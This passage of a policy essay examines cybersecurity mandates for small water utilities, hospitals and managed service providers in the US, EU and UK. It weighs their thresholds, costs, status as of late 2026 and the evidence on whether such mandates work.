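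The second proposal, from Representative Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, would create a Water Risk and Resilience Organization, in which people with experience of running water systems would draft requirements for EPA to approve. AWWA opposed the 2023 memo but supports this plan for mandatory standards. AWWA (2023) called for strong cybersecurity measures but said that sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job".

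An industry body would probably know better than EPA what a small plant can manage. But utilities would have an interest in writing easy standards, and EPA's approval would be the main safeguard against that. Crawford's bill would also leave systems serving fewer than about 3,300 people exempt.

### Hospitals

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already requires US hospitals to protect electronic patient data, but hospitals can decide that some of its measures are not reasonable for them and use an alternative. In January 2025 the US health department proposed removing most of that choice. Hospitals would have to encrypt data, use multi-factor authentication, separate parts of their networks and have a written plan for restoring critical systems within 72 hours.

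The department estimated that the proposal would cost everyone covered, including insurers and suppliers, about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or $33 billion in total. Hospital groups asked the government to withdraw it. They objected to the unfunded cost and the short timetable, and argued that many of the worst breaches begin at suppliers.

Companies that make electronic health records had a more technical objection. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) points out that the proposal would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source. A large hospital's lawyers and engineers could work out what that means, but a rural hospital might have to pay a consultant to interpret it.

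The HIPAA security update is not in force. The health department removed the final rule from its current agenda, and the EHR Association says it is delayed until at least July 2027. In November 2026, the department completed a separate HIPAA rule on privacy, which took almost six years to go from proposal to final rule, according to Alder (2026) in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*. At that pace, the security update would arrive in December 2030.

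New York set its own cybersecurity rules for general hospitals without waiting for the federal government. The rules took effect in October 2024, and hospitals had a year to comply with most of them. Hospitals must have a security programme, test their defences, appoint a chief information security officer and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The officer can work for an outside company, which helps hospitals that cannot recruit their own.

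New York estimated that a hospital, depending on its size, would spend $250,000 to $10 million setting up its programme and $50,000 to $2 million a year running it. The state did not expect hospitals to meet the whole cost themselves, and had set aside $500 million to help health care providers improve their technology. A poorer state would find this approach hard to copy.

In July 2025 New York also proposed rules that would require water systems serving more than 3,300 people to control access to their computers, train staff and report incidents within 24 hours. Systems serving more than 50,000 would also have to monitor their networks. The tiers match what utilities of different sizes can do, but even these rules would leave out the smallest systems.

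### Reporting attacks

Only federal civilian agencies now have to report cyberattacks to CISA. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 law, will extend that duty to covered organisations once CISA's detailed rule takes effect. They will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

CISA's 2024 proposal would require hospitals with at least 100 beds to report cyberattacks. It would also cover "critical access hospitals", a federal category of mostly rural hospitals with no more than 25 beds. Small water systems would be exempt, though, because the requirement would apply only to those serving more than 3,300 people.

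CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish its cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported a new target date, which the agency also missed. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November.

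A common objection to incident reporting rules is that they duplicate one another. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says that officials have paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements. Duplication matters most to very small utilities, because the person filling in the forms may also be running the plant by hand.

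Reporting an attack can help officials warn other organisations, though it comes too late to protect the victim. A 72-hour deadline is slow for a campaign like the one in July, which reached more than 30 Minnesota systems in two days. In the longer term, reporting would improve the evidence. Nobody knows how often small utilities are attacked, and CIRCIA would provide a count for those above the threshold. The reports would provide much less evidence about AI, because victims usually can't tell whether an attacker used it.

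### Europe and Britain

The NIS2 directive, the European Union's main cybersecurity law for essential services, covers water, health care and managed service providers, among other sectors. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff, or with both annual turnover and total assets above €10 million. They must manage their own risks and those from suppliers, and give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

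Countries can include some smaller organisations, such as the only provider of an essential service, and each decides whether to cover local government. The effect of the size threshold depends on how a country organises its services. All ten Dutch drinking water companies are large enough to be covered. In the United States, the same threshold would exempt nearly all of the 40,000 smallest water systems.

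NIS2 has been in force since January 2023, but each EU country has to write it into national law. The deadline was October 2024, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully done so. A village clinic's protection can therefore depend on which country it is in.

Britain's existing regulations cover drinking water suppliers that serve at least 200,000 people. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would add managed service providers, data centres and critical suppliers, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). It is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December.

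Managed service providers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours and then tell customers likely to have been harmed. A notice several days later would not have prevented an attack like the one in Texas in 2019, but it could help customers find out what went wrong and what to repair.

The bill would also cover only about 1,000 of Britain's more than 11,000 managed service providers, because it exempts small firms unless regulators designate them as critical suppliers. A firm as small as the Oregon couple's would normally be exempt.

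Most of the public sector is outside the bill too. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that a House of Lords committee called the bill's baseline requirements useful but its scope limited. The committee wants wider rules and regulators with enough resources to enforce them. Some MPs worry that the rules will be too burdensome, and in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, one asks ministers to keep reporting duties on small businesses as light as possible.

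An October amendment to the UK bill would help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details would come later, in secondary legislation.

| Rule | Smallest organisations normally covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US water risk assessments | Systems serving more than 3,300 people | In force |
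| HIPAA Security Rule update | Hospitals of every size | Delayed to at least July 2027 |
| New York hospital rules | General hospitals of every size | In force |
| CIRCIA reporting, as proposed | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people; critical access hospitals | Not in force; at the White House on 10 November |
| EU NIS2 directive | 50 staff, or turnover and assets above €10 million | In force, but many countries were late |
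| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Medium-sized managed providers | Before Parliament |

### Do mandates work?

The electricity sector is the usual model for security rules in the water sector. Under a 2005 law, the industry-funded North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts security standards, and a federal regulator approves them or sends them back. Companies that break them can face fines of more than $1 million a day.

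The first version of the standards let power companies decide which of their assets were critical and therefore needed protection. In 2009 NERC's security chief complained that only 29% of the power plant owners and operators who answered a survey had identified any critical assets. NERC later replaced this choice with fixed criteria. The water law lets utilities certify their own assessments, which gives them similar freedom to do very little.

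Enforcement later became much tougher. In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations. The fine shows that auditors found problems and that ignoring the rules could be expensive, but not that attackers broke into fewer power companies. No public study appears to have compared break-ins before and after the standards. Simply comparing power companies with water utilities wouldn't show whether the standards worked either, because power companies are generally larger and richer.

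The electricity standards also mostly leave out the organisations most like a village waterworks. They cover the high-voltage grid and the plants that feed it, but largely exempt local distribution. They are therefore better evidence of how mandates affect large companies than of how they would affect a town with no security staff.

The evidence is stronger for a much simpler duty, telling people when their data has been stolen. In 2011 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues compared US states before and after they required companies to do this, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The benefit was modest, but the laws left companies free to choose their own defences.

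Hospitals are a less encouraging example, because they have had to follow the HIPAA Security Rule for about two decades and ransomware still shuts them down. Supporters of the update can argue that the old rule is too flexible. New York may offer a better test, because researchers could compare its hospitals with similar ones in neighbouring states, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

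### Rules without money

A fine can change a council's decision if the town can afford the precaution. In the earlier example, the council saves $4,000 a year by rejecting a $10,000 security measure. A $20,000 fine would cancel that saving if the town had a one-in-five chance each year of having to pay it. But EPA has acted against only about 0.2% of covered systems a year, and at that rate the fine would have to be about $1.9 million to have the same effect. More inspections would be much fairer than fines large enough to bankrupt a town.

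If the town doesn't have $10,000, a fine takes money from it without improving its security. Its managers may then do whatever satisfies an inspector most cheaply, which is often to buy a template and fill in the blanks. In the 2018 water law, Congress authorised grants for utilities to act on their risk assessments but never provided the money, the Congressional Research Service reports.

Opponents also warn that cybersecurity rules could force hospitals and water systems to close. There seems to be no documented US case, though a large new cost could plausibly close a hospital that barely breaks even. A town can't simply stop supplying water, so a costly rule would more likely lead to higher bills, a merger or noncompliance.

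The usual argument for legal requirements is that voluntary guidance has failed, and the July attacks give it some support because they followed months of warnings. But a legal duty would mainly help with utilities that knew about the problem, could afford to fix it and had put it off. It would do less for a utility where nobody knows what a controller is connected to.

A narrow rule would avoid much of this difficulty. For example, the law could ban unprotected controllers on the public internet and default passwords on any equipment that someone can reach remotely. Officials can check from outside for exposed equipment, as EPA's inspector general did for more than 1,000 large systems, so the utility would have little paperwork. Officials would still need to find out who owns each device and check passwords on site. A small system could get a warning, free help and time to make repairs before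 any fine.

### Duties on makers and providers

A law could require the outside firms that set up small utilities' control systems to change default passwords, take exposed equipment off the internet and leave written instructions. That would put the duty on people who understand the work. It would also be cheaper to enforce, because one contractor may serve dozens of towns.

Equipment makers have even wider reach. The first duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026 (Flack, 2026, *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*), and makers of connected products must now report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027 they will also have to sell products with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

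These duties will reach old plants slowly. If controllers last 20 years, as assumed earlier, only a quarter will have been replaced after five years. A controller could spend 15 of its 20 years without updates if its maker supports it only for the minimum period. Regulators could require longer support for industrial equipment, though makers would probably charge more for it.

Britain already bans easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices such as home cameras, but that law does not cover industrial controllers. The government has also considered banning essential services from buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). A ban on new purchases would cost little when safe alternatives exist, but an order to remove equipment early could cost a small utility far more than protecting that equipment would.

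Rules for suppliers also need to cover small firms. The British bill would exempt most managed providers, including some of those least likely to have security staff. US states could license the contractors who connect water systems to the internet, as they already license the people who operate them. This would reach the 40,000 systems that federal law exempts, because the duty would apply to the contractor whatever the size of the customer. A licence might require only a short course and a few basic precautions. If it demanded much more, some rural contractors might stop doing the work, and their customers could struggle to replace them.
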